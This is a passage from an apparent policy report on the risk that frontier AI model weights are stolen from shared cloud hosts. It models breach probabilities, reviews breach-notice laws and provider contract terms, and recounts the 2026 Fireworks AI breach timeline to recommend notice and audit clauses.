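| Reflection AI | SpaceX | Not public |

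OpenAI has quickly added cloud providers. From 2019 to 2023, its contract required all training and inference to run on Microsoft's Azure, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. By July 2026, OpenAI listed six cloud companies for its business products across 25 countries, with Microsoft the only one listed in 23 of them. ABI Research's *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension* gives a rare breakdown of the new capacity OpenAI has committed to, with three gigawatts for inference and two for training.

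Anthropic's training and inference are harder to separate. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon opened an $11 billion campus dedicated to both in late 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms, shows that in July Anthropic listed Google, Amazon and Microsoft as worldwide hosts for all its products, and a Palantir cloud for its government version. SpaceX wasn't on the list, even though Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. Those GPUs may have been used for research or training, or the list may have been out of date.

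Mistral is a different case because it publishes the weights of many of its models, and a thief gains nothing by stealing those. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) states that most customers run its models in their own data centres and clouds. Each of those customers may be another host for its unpublished models. *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe* (Alsop, 2026) reports that Mistral is also adding its own machines, including a cluster at a Paris site owned by the data-centre company Digital Realty.

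Google hosts the most developers in the table: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and itself. OpenAI and Anthropic share four hosts: Microsoft, Google, Amazon and CoreWeave.

This will probably last. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic lost confidence in one of these providers, it could stop running its best models there, but it would normally have to keep paying.

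Spending is a poor measure of exposure, though, because even a host with a small share of the work holds complete copies of the weights. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft, for example, is about 5% of the $895.4 billion it has committed to computing and infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that the Claude services that cloud companies sell to their own customers used only about 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025, but those services run on machines that Anthropic may not control.

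Anthropic's own data-centre programme, Anthropic Direct, may also add hosts. Partners provide the buildings and power and manage the data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If the partners also run the servers, each partner belongs in the table.

### One developer on several clouds

Suppose that each provider has a 2% chance a year of a breach that exposes the weights of every developer it hosts. This figure is illustrative, and the lack of publicly known breaches isn't enough evidence to produce a better one. If five providers had each hosted frontier weights for four years, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of no breaches even at a yearly risk of 14% per provider.

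A developer with readable weights on one cloud then faces a 2% yearly chance of exposure. With copies on three clouds whose breaches are independent, the chance is:

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

Over five years it comes to about 26%, compared with just under 10% for a single cloud.

Spreading copies across clouds raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy, but it lowers the risk of an outage. If three clouds are each down 1% of the time, independently, and any one can carry the whole load, the developer is offline only about one-millionth of the time.

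This figure resembles the 6% guess in the discussion of *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* only by coincidence, because that guess was about theft by the hosts themselves.

The calculation is more useful for each model than for each company. A model still in training may exist at only one provider, which gives it a 2% chance of exposure. Once it goes on sale at all five of Anthropic's hosts, the chance would be 9.6%, or 5.9% if SpaceX and CoreWeave held no copy. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure by keeping its most sensitive models on fewer hosts, even if it needs every provider's chips for the others.

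### Several developers on one cloud

Suppose two developers each keep their weights on a single cloud. If they use separate clouds, the chance that breaches expose both developers' weights in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If they share a cloud and any breach would reach every tenant, the chance is 2%, 50 times as high.

| Arrangement | At least one developer exposed | Both exposed | Average number exposed per year |
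|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud each, separate | 3.96% | 0.04% | 0.04 |
| One cloud, shared | 2% | 2% | 0.04 |
| Three clouds each, all separate | 11.4% | 0.35% | 0.12 |
| Three clouds, all shared | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.12 |

When developers share a cloud provider, they tend to be exposed at the same time, so years with exposures are rarer but affect more developers. The average number of developers exposed stays the same. That average rises when developers use additional providers, and if they add the same ones, the risk of being exposed together rises too.

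OpenAI and Anthropic are closest to the last row. If all four of their common hosts held readable copies of both companies' models, the chance of a breach exposing both would be about 7.8% a year, using the same invented 2% annual risk per host. The real figure could be far lower, because some of those hosts may hold only smaller or older models, and few breaches would reach every tenant.

### How many tenants a breach reaches

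Some breaches reach only the tenants on one server, while a flaw such as CosmosEscape could have given an attacker access to every account in a service. Intruders also don't always use all their access. Storm-0558, for example, entered only a small fraction of the mailboxes its key could open.

If a breach has only a 10% chance of reaching any particular developer's weights, the yearly risk for one developer on three clouds falls from 5.9% to about 0.6%. For two developers on the same cloud, the yearly chance that both are exposed falls from 2% to 0.02%, assuming that reaching one developer's weights makes it no easier to reach the other's.

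That last condition is doubtful, because a thief who breaks into a provider for one company's weights and finds that the same key opens a rival's storage would probably take both. If a thief who reached one developer had an 80% chance of reaching the other, the chance of losing both developers' weights would be 0.16% on a shared cloud and 0.0004% on separate clouds. Sharing would then make a double theft 400 times as likely, rather than 50 times. Limited reach makes every kind of exposure less likely, but it can also increase the risk of sharing a cloud relative to using separate ones.

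Using separate signing keys and administrators for each customer would weaken this link, so two developers whose shared provider does this may have less joint risk than their place on the map suggests.

### Parts that separate clouds have in common

Clouds with different owners use many of the same components. Nvidia's container software, Linux's KVM hypervisor, OpenBMC and AMI's management firmware have all had serious flaws, and one such flaw could give an attacker a way into several clouds. The attacker would still have to break into each cloud before its owner installed the fix, so developers are less likely to be breached together through a shared flaw than through a shared provider.

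Reliability engineers handle this by splitting a risk into a part that strikes each system separately and a part that strikes all of them together. Suppose that a tenth of the 2% comes from common components:

| | No common part | A tenth of the risk in common |
|---|---|---|
| One developer on three clouds | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Two developers on separate clouds, both exposed | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| Two developers on the same cloud, both exposed | 2% | 2% |

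Even a small common part makes joint exposure on separate clouds almost six times as likely. Using separate clouds still makes joint exposure less likely, but by a factor of about nine instead of 50. The risk to one developer with several copies goes down slightly, because some of the breaches now happen in the same year.

Chips are the most obvious shared component. OpenAI runs mainly on Nvidia chips, whichever cloud it uses. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity by power at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 35% to 70%. A flaw in Nvidia's firmware would therefore threaten more of OpenAI's machines than Anthropic's. This difference makes a single flaw less likely to expose every copy of the weights both companies hold, but it does little to protect Anthropic itself, since a thief can attack whichever type of chip is easiest.

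The large clouds have less in common in their identity systems, which each company mostly builds for itself. The flaw that Mollema found in Microsoft's Entra ID gave no access to Amazon's or Google's accounts. A developer can still create shared exposure by letting its staff sign in to every cloud through one login service. Anthropic has also built software that distributes its work across the chips of different providers, which Forlini describes as a way to lower costs and reduce dependence on any one supplier. How much access this software has isn't public, but if it can start machines and load weights in every cloud, an intruder who took it over could reach all the copies without breaching any of the providers.

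Two providers on the map can also use the same machines. Microsoft rents some of its GPUs from other companies, and Epoch AI thinks Microsoft was the customer that supplied 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. A developer with contracts with both Microsoft and CoreWeave might therefore have only one company operating the underlying servers. An intruder can also enter through a provider's own provider, as in the second Fireworks breach. Before counting two clouds as independent, a developer should check who operates the physical machines that hold each copy of its weights.

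### How financial regulators count

Banks have had a similar problem for longer. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including important subcontractors. Before signing a contract for an important function, a firm must also consider whether it would depend too heavily on one supplier or on several closely connected ones.

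Supervisors combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms depend on. They then judge how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical work and how easily they could replace it. Suppliers that meet the criteria come under direct EU oversight. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

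No AI law seems to require a comparable count for model weights, and no insurer seems to make one. California's SB 53 deals with each developer's framework separately, so a regulator could find every framework acceptable without noticing that the developers all depend on the same cloud. Cyber insurers do estimate how many of their customers one cloud outage would hit, because the claims would arrive together. Stolen weights are harder to insure because insurers have no past claims to base a price on, and nobody can restore the secrecy of a copied file.

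Developers have little reason to estimate shared exposure themselves because, under the simple assumptions above, a developer's own risk is 2% whether or not its rival uses the same cloud. The joint loss matters to those who depend on more than one developer, such as insurers, investors in several AI companies, and governments.

A regulator could borrow the banks' register but should be careful with the rest of the method. Banks mainly worry that a cloud will stop working, and a second provider that can take over is a good remedy. But if an AI developer keeps its model weights with a second provider, there is another copy to steal. A rule that rewarded developers for being able to switch clouds quickly could therefore make theft more likely, unless the spare copy stayed encrypted, with its key stored elsewhere, until the developer needed it.

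A register for weights would need an entry for each place that holds a readable copy of a model. Each entry would name the company that operates the machines, any company it rents from and whoever controls the decryption key. Combining the entries would show how many developers' best models a single breach could reach. The register would also show thieves where to find the weights, so the regulator would have to keep it secret and protect it about as well as the weights themselves.

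### Whether to concentrate the defence

Putting several developers on one cloud may improve security by concentrating the money and skill for defence there too. One provider with a large security team and several rich customers demanding improvements may be much harder to breach than two providers with small teams. In related advice, RAND recommends that individual developers keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems.

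Suppose two developers use separate small clouds, each with a 4% yearly chance of a breach, and a well-defended cloud has a 1% chance. Moving both developers to the well-defended cloud cuts the yearly chance of losing at least one model from 7.8% to 1%, but raises the chance of losing both from 0.16% to 1%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the second theft adds. If the main concern is terrorists or a hostile state getting a dangerous model, the first theft may do most of the damage. In that case a shared cloud is better even with no improvement in security, because the chance of at least one theft is 2%, compared with 3.96% for separate clouds (the first two rows of the earlier table). An insurer that would have to pay both developers may prefer separate clouds, and so may a government that relies on one developer's models to defend against misuse of another's.

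The main objection to sharing a provider is that a cloud with several frontier models is a more valuable target. If each provider has a 2% chance of being breached, sharing makes a first theft less likely only until the extra attention from attackers roughly doubles that chance. A top-priority state operation might well raise it that much. An ordinary criminal group probably wouldn't, because it would already consider a hyperscaler worth attacking for its other customers.

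The leading developers are not following the argument for concentration. Converge Digest describes Anthropic's use of many providers as a deliberate strategy, and OpenAI's list of hosts is just as long. Both companies need more chips than any one provider can readily supply, and neither wants to depend on a single supplier. But spreading over the same clouds gives attackers more places to steal weights from and creates a high chance of joint loss. It also makes each company rely on several security teams instead of one.

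## Securing breach notice and audit rights

A developer with weights at several providers needs to know quickly when one of them is breached, and usually depends on that provider to tell it. The breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 show how slow that notice can be. Fireworks is far smaller than a hyperscaler, but it was both a provider to its own customers and a tenant of another cloud company, so its case covers both the provider's and the customer's position.

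### How Fireworks' customers found out

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds someone misusing its internal credentials and starts to contain the breach |
| 7 October | The intruder uses compromised credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first notice and warns Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| 13 October | Uber's investigation confirms that the intruder accessed personal information |
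| 23 October | Criminals attack the cloud company that hosts Fireworks' development machines |
| 24 October | The intruder reaches those machines, and Fireworks detects it the same day |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of data, which turns out to be made-up test data |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be involved |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which Notion data the intruders accessed |
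| 9 November | Fireworks publishes a wider account, and Notion contacts affected customers |
| 10 November | Uber dates its notice to drivers |

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compiles much of this timeline from the companies' own notices. 杨 gives the dates of Fireworks' first notice and of its detection of the second breach. Nobody has published when the first intruder got in, or whether and when the cloud company warned Fireworks. Fireworks has not explained how it lost the credentials.

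Someone read Uber's data a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse, and Uber heard about it two days after that. A warning on 6 October might have let Uber cut the connection before the data was read. Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, says Uber had set alerts for unauthorised access but "no alerts were triggered" because the intruder used Fireworks' own credentials. A developer whose alarms treat its provider's service accounts as normal would also miss an intruder using them.

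Fireworks' first notice also understated the damage. According to David, the company initially had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models or datasets. A month later it reported that the intruder had reached datasets and unfinished model weights in a limited set of accounts.

KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), a German article, says those weights were exposed in the second breach, which would mean that an attack on an underlying cloud provider has already exposed some customers' weights. Claims Journal, which quotes Fireworks' notice, and David both say the weights were exposed in the first breach. Their account is more likely, but customers shouldn't have to work this out from press reports.

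A slow warning can also let one breach lead to others. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from Cursor's coding agents. David reports that credentials left in those records led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tampered version was available on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October, more than three weeks after Fireworks found the first misuse. None of the companies has confirmed that the same intrusion caused all the incidents.

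KIberblick reports that Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep Notion's data, and that Notion learned only during its investigation that Fireworks had kept it anyway. Notion deleted everything it had at Fireworks on 4 November, two days before hearing that customer data might be involved, and then relied on Fireworks for a copy of what the intruders had seen. Deleting the data was understandable, but a victim that deletes its data immediately may lose evidence it needs later.

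Other suppliers have done better and worse at giving notice. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that Braintrust discovered a breach of its Amazon account on 4 May and emailed customers the next day, with technical clues to help them search their own systems. The analytics company Mixpanel detected a breach on 8 November 2025 and soon told its customer OpenAI, but according to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI didn't tell its users until 26 November.

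In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and added three more by 3 November. One was Brev, an Nvidia service for renting GPU machines, whose incident ran from 4 to 20 October.

### Whether the law makes a provider tell its tenants

Uber's case became public partly because American states require companies to report stolen driver's licence numbers. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) drew on a notice that California's attorney general had posted. The notice didn't name Fireworks. No similar filing identifies the customers whose unfinished weights the intruders reached.

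Five other sets of rules might seem to fill this gap.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Status | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(2), the EU's privacy law | A company that processes personal data for another learns of a breach of that data | "Without undue delay", to the customer | In force since 2018 | Covered only if they count as personal data |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | A significant incident at a cloud provider or other covered company | Early warning in 24 hours and a fuller report in 72, to a national authority; customers in some cases | Works through national laws, due by October 2024; many countries were late | Covered for the authority, but doubtful for the tenant |
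| DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms | A major technology incident at a financial firm | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 of learning of it, to the firm's supervisor | Applies since January 2025 | Covers any data, but only for financial firms |
| US securities rules, Form 8-K | A listed company decides that an incident is material to investors | Four business days, in a public filing | In effect since December 2023 | Covered if the loss is material to that company |
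| CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure | A covered company reasonably believes a substantial incident has occurred | 72 hours, to CISA | Final rule still pending in September 2026 | Probably covered if the incident is substantial, but the tenant gets no notice |

The GDPR comes closest to what a developer needs, because it requires the provider to tell its customer about a breach directly. But this duty covers only personal data, which weights usually are not. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. A developer could therefore argue that its weights are personal data, but few would want to, because the same argument could give people privacy rights over the model.

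NIS2 covers more kinds of data. Under a 2024 EU regulation, an incident at a cloud provider can be significant if a suspected attack compromises the confidentiality of stored data, a description that fits stolen weights well. The duty to tell customers is narrower. It applies, where appropriate, to incidents likely to harm the service they receive, and a thief can copy weights without disrupting that service.

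DORA's deadlines bind the bank, which can meet them only if its provider tells it in time. The law therefore requires contracts for important services to set out when the provider must report problems to the bank. An AI developer can ask for similar clauses but has no legal right to them.

The American securities rule covers incidents on systems that a listed company uses as well as those it owns. Losing its best model would almost certainly be material to a listed AI developer. The same breach might not be material to a hyperscaler with hundreds of billions of dollars in sales, which might then never have to file. The four days for filing start only once the company decides that the incident is material, although it must decide without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

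CIRCIA would get the information to the government sooner. Its 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so the company couldn't wait for proof. But Congress left the details to CISA, which missed its original deadline of October 2025. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a new target, and Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) warned in September that the final rule could still change who has to report and what.

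None of the five reliably requires a cloud provider to tell an AI developer that someone has taken its weights.

### What the developer has to report

Developers have reporting duties of their own, but two of the three main ones may not apply to a simple theft.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition includes unauthorised access to model weights or their removal, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. Under that part of the definition, a developer that discovered a foreign state had copied its best model would not have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury.

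New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 counted a theft of weights as an incident if it was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act, including its definition of an incident, much closer to California's law, so New York, like California, may learn of a theft only after an injury.

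The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most useful of the three for this purpose. It treats the removal of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a developer must report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was injured. The code is voluntary, but most leading developers have signed at least its safety chapter. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

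All these deadlines start running when the developer finds out, so a provider that is slow to tell the developer also delays reports to the government. Suppose a provider discovers an intrusion on 1 March but doesn't tell the developer until 22 March. The developer's report to the AI Office would be due on 27 March. If the theft had also caused an injury, reports would be due in New York on 25 March and in California on 6 April. Even if the developer met every deadline, the first regulator might not learn of the theft until 24 days after the provider discovered the intrusion.

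The simplest fix would be a law requiring cloud providers to report suspected theft of frontier weights to the developer and the government at the same time. Until a legislature passes one, a developer has to secure its own right to notice by contract.

### Standard terms at the three hyperscalers

The table compares the standard public terms and default settings of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in 2025. Large AI developers negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret, so these terms are a starting point.

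| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it promises notice | Without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach | Promptly and without undue delay | Promptly and without undue delay |
| Data the promise covers | Personal data that the customer uploads | All data that the customer supplies | All data that the customer supplies |
| Log of changes to settings | Kept for 90 days | Kept for 90 days | Kept for 400 days |
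| Log of each read of a stored file | Off until the customer turns it on | Off until the customer turns it on | Off for most services |
| Record of access by provider staff | No general log, because Amazon designs its main systems to keep staff out | Customers can approve some requests and see them logged | A log for eligible customers |
| Audit | Reports from Amazon's chosen auditors | Reports, with further audits where privacy law requires them | Reports, with inspections where privacy law gives a right to them |

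The most important difference for weights is that Amazon defines customer data more narrowly than Microsoft and Google, whose definitions are broad enough to include them. Amazon promises breach notice in a data-processing addendum written for privacy law, so a developer that relies on the standard terms may have no explicit right to be told if its weights are stolen.

All three promises apply only once the provider becomes aware of a breach that affected the customer's data. This is a weakness because an intruder with a stolen signing key might be able to read a customer's files without leaving proof. The provider could know about the stolen key for weeks and still honestly conclude that it has nothing to report to that customer. None of the standard terms sets a deadline in hours, either.

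The default logs are also poorly suited to weights because they record new access rules but usually not when an account that already had permission reads a checkpoint. More detailed logging costs money and produces a lot of data, so a developer may want it only for the storage that holds weights, where it is well worth the price. Even the detailed log does not record an intruder copying the file through the infrastructure beneath the storage service.

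### What audit reports establish

Providers usually answer questions about their security with a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or, for government work, a FedRAMP authorisation. Each is real evidence, but a developer has to check what it covers.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a provider's controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The provider writes the description of the system under review and can exclude its suppliers' controls. A report on a neocloud may therefore leave out the landlord that guards the building. The auditors also test samples. If technicians skipped a required check in 1% of repairs, a random sample of 25 would have about a 22% chance of including one of them:

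1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22%

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. Certification confirms that a company has a working process for finding risks, choosing controls and correcting failures. It normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. Customers see the certificate and its scope but seldom the auditors' detailed findings, so they can't use the certificate to check how old the provider's signing keys are.

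FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires providers to meet a long catalogue of government controls, pay for an outside assessment and keep reporting afterwards. Yet the federal departments that Storm-0558 spied on were using a service with FedRAMP approval. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that government requirements didn't consistently include sound handling of keys and tokens. It recommended regular reviews of old approvals and special reviews by government experts for the most important services. It also wanted FedRAMP to require providers to log access to sensitive data and give customers those logs free of charge.

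These reports are good for identifying providers that lack ordinary security discipline, and a developer should be wary of a provider that can't produce any. They are weak evidence that a provider would withstand an attack the auditors didn't consider. A developer should check that the report covers the data centres, GPU servers, BMCs and identity system that will handle its weights, and should ask for the auditors' list of exceptions.

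### Audit rights for banks, and for AI's outside assessors

DORA requires that when a cloud service supports an important function, the contract give the bank unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the provider, either itself or through someone it appoints. The bank can copy relevant documents on site, and its supervisor has the same rights. If an inspection would affect other customers, the bank and the provider can agree on another form of assurance. Several banks can also share one audit, which saves money and makes it practical to hire specialists.

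AI developers can use DORA as a precedent even though they aren't banks. The hyperscalers already sign contracts that meet its rules, so they can't easily argue that customer audits are impossible. Even with audit rights, a bank's auditors may lack the skill to find a weakness in a hypervisor, and a visit that the provider expects is unlikely to catch an executive who is hiding something.

AI developers have recently let in outside assessors. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with a defined scope. No cloud provider seems to have publicly agreed to let these assessors examine its systems.

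A developer can't authorise outside assessors to inspect its cloud host without the host's agreement. Inspecting an Amazon data centre, for example, would require Amazon's consent. An assessor with an Anthropic employee's access could see at most what the employee can, such as Anthropic's own logs and perhaps its hosting contracts. Without the host's consent, assessors could still check whether the developer's claims about weight security depend on host controls that nobody outside the host has tested. If the hosting contract lets the developer appoint an auditor, the developer could choose one of these assessors, though most of them specialise in models and would need people who know hardware and cloud security.

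### The Board's advice on telling victims

A breach notice can arrive on time and still fail to warn the victim. After the Storm-0558 breach, Microsoft contacted victims by text message, email and pop-up, but some took the warnings for spam and ignored them. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed the password without using the email's link and learned what had happened only when the FBI contacted him a month later. Microsoft's first public post named the Commerce Department as a victim without warning the department.

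Legal and contractual limits also kept Microsoft from freely telling the government who the victims were. It gave the FBI a list of affected US accounts on 10 July 2023, more than three weeks after the State Department's call.

The Cyber Safety Review Board proposed a distinctive phone alert for serious cases, similar to the emergency alerts for missing children, and wanted providers to confirm that victims had received their warnings. It also made several recommendations that suit a company better than an individual:

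- Providers should explain early in an investigation both what they know and what they don't.
- They should promptly correct any significant error in what they have told customers.
- They should publish all their vulnerabilities, including those that customers don't have to fix.
- They should report suspected state attacks on their own systems to the US government even if no law requires it.

The second recommendation responds to Microsoft's failure to correct errors in its explanation of how it lost the signing key. Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers were judging the safety of Microsoft's cloud on the assumption that the company had found and fixed the flaw. Fireworks' first notice had a similar effect, though Fireworks seems to have learned more after sending it.

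The Board suggested that providers give customers six months of access logs for free, and also keep some of their own most valuable logs for at least ten years. The ten-year period would suit records of who has used a signing key, because a thief might keep a stolen model, or the key to one, for years before using it.

### Contract points to negotiate

A developer has the most influence over its cloud contract before it signs. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion each to Google and Amazon, and a customer of that size can ask for terms that a start-up can't. A smaller developer should concentrate on the first four rows.

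| Point | What to ask for | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Name weights, checkpoints and their encryption keys, whether or not they contain personal data | Standard terms written for privacy law |
| Trigger | Reasonable suspicion that someone has reached a system or key that could open the developer's data | A provider that waits for proof of access |
| Deadline | First warning within 24 hours, then daily updates that list what the provider still doesn't know | Uber heard three days after Fireworks found the misuse |
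| Contact | Named people on both sides, a phone call with a way to verify the caller, and a practice run twice a year | Victims who mistook warnings for spam |
| Suppliers | The same duties for every company the provider rents from | The second Fireworks breach |
| Logs | Every read of the weights, every use of their keys and every access by staff, copied to the developer within minutes | Storm-0558's victims without a premium licence |
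| Evidence | The provider preserves logs and affected disks until the developer releases them | Missing records of how the signing key was stolen |
| Retention | Proof of deletion, and a right to search for leftover copies | Fireworks' broken promise to Notion |
| Audit | A yearly inspection of named systems and another after any serious incident, by an auditor the developer chooses | Reports that cover the wrong systems |
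| Sharing | Advance permission for both sides to inform governments, regulators and outside assessors | Microsoft's difficulty in identifying victims to the FBI |
| Exit | A right to move the weights and suspend minimum payments after a serious breach | Long commitments that a developer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity |

Providers will object most to the trigger for notice. A hyperscaler investigates suspicious events constantly, and a customer notified of all of them will soon ignore the notices. The contract can solve this by listing the few systems that matter, such as the signing keys that cover the developer's accounts, the storage and key services it uses, and the BMCs of its own servers. The provider's lawyers may also fear that an early warning will look like an admission of fault. The developer loses nothing by agreeing that it isn't one.

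A provider may also need to delay notifying the developer of a breach because the police have asked it to. The contract can allow a delay for a fixed period if a government agency requests it in writing, and require the provider to notify the developer as soon as that period ends.

### Where the days go

The table combines delays from two real cases into one sequence. The second delay is correct only if the data Notion lost was taken in the second Fireworks breach, as KIberblick's account implies. If the data was taken in the first breach, that delay was 27 days.

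| Stage | Example | Days lost |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to its discovery | Storm-0558, from 15 May to 16 June 2023 | At least 32 |
| From discovery to the first warning | Fireworks to Notion, from 24 October to 2 November 2026 | 9 |
| From the warning to a list of what the intruders accessed | Fireworks to Notion, from 2 to 8 November | 6 |
| From the list to the customer's own notice | Notion, from 8 to 9 November | 1 |
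| Total | | At least 48 |

If the contract required a warning within a day of the provider discovering a breach and a list of affected data three days later, the total delay would fall from 48 days to 37. That is worth having, but most of the delay comes before the provider discovers the breach, and a notice clause can't shorten that part.

Better logs can let a developer detect an intrusion before its cloud provider does, as a customer with the right log did in the Storm-0558 case. If a developer's own alarm caught the first unexpected read of an archived checkpoint within a day, and the provider then took three days to work out what else the intruder had reached, the developer could respond fully by about the fifth day. A developer that can press for only one improvement should choose better logs, as long as it has people to watch them.

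Even notice within five days comes too late to stop an intruder who can copy the weights in six hours. A fast warning is still useful because the intruder may come back for the next model, or may hold credentials that work at another provider. The developer can cancel those credentials, refuse to release decryption keys to the affected provider, tell the government, and look for signs that someone is running the stolen model.

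A developer should start responding to a provider's breach before it knows the full extent of the loss. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the morning after the first warning, when it still believed that the intruders had seen only test data. A developer that serves millions of people from one provider can't safely disconnect that quickly unless it has decided in advance which models to shut down, which to move and who can give the order at any hour.
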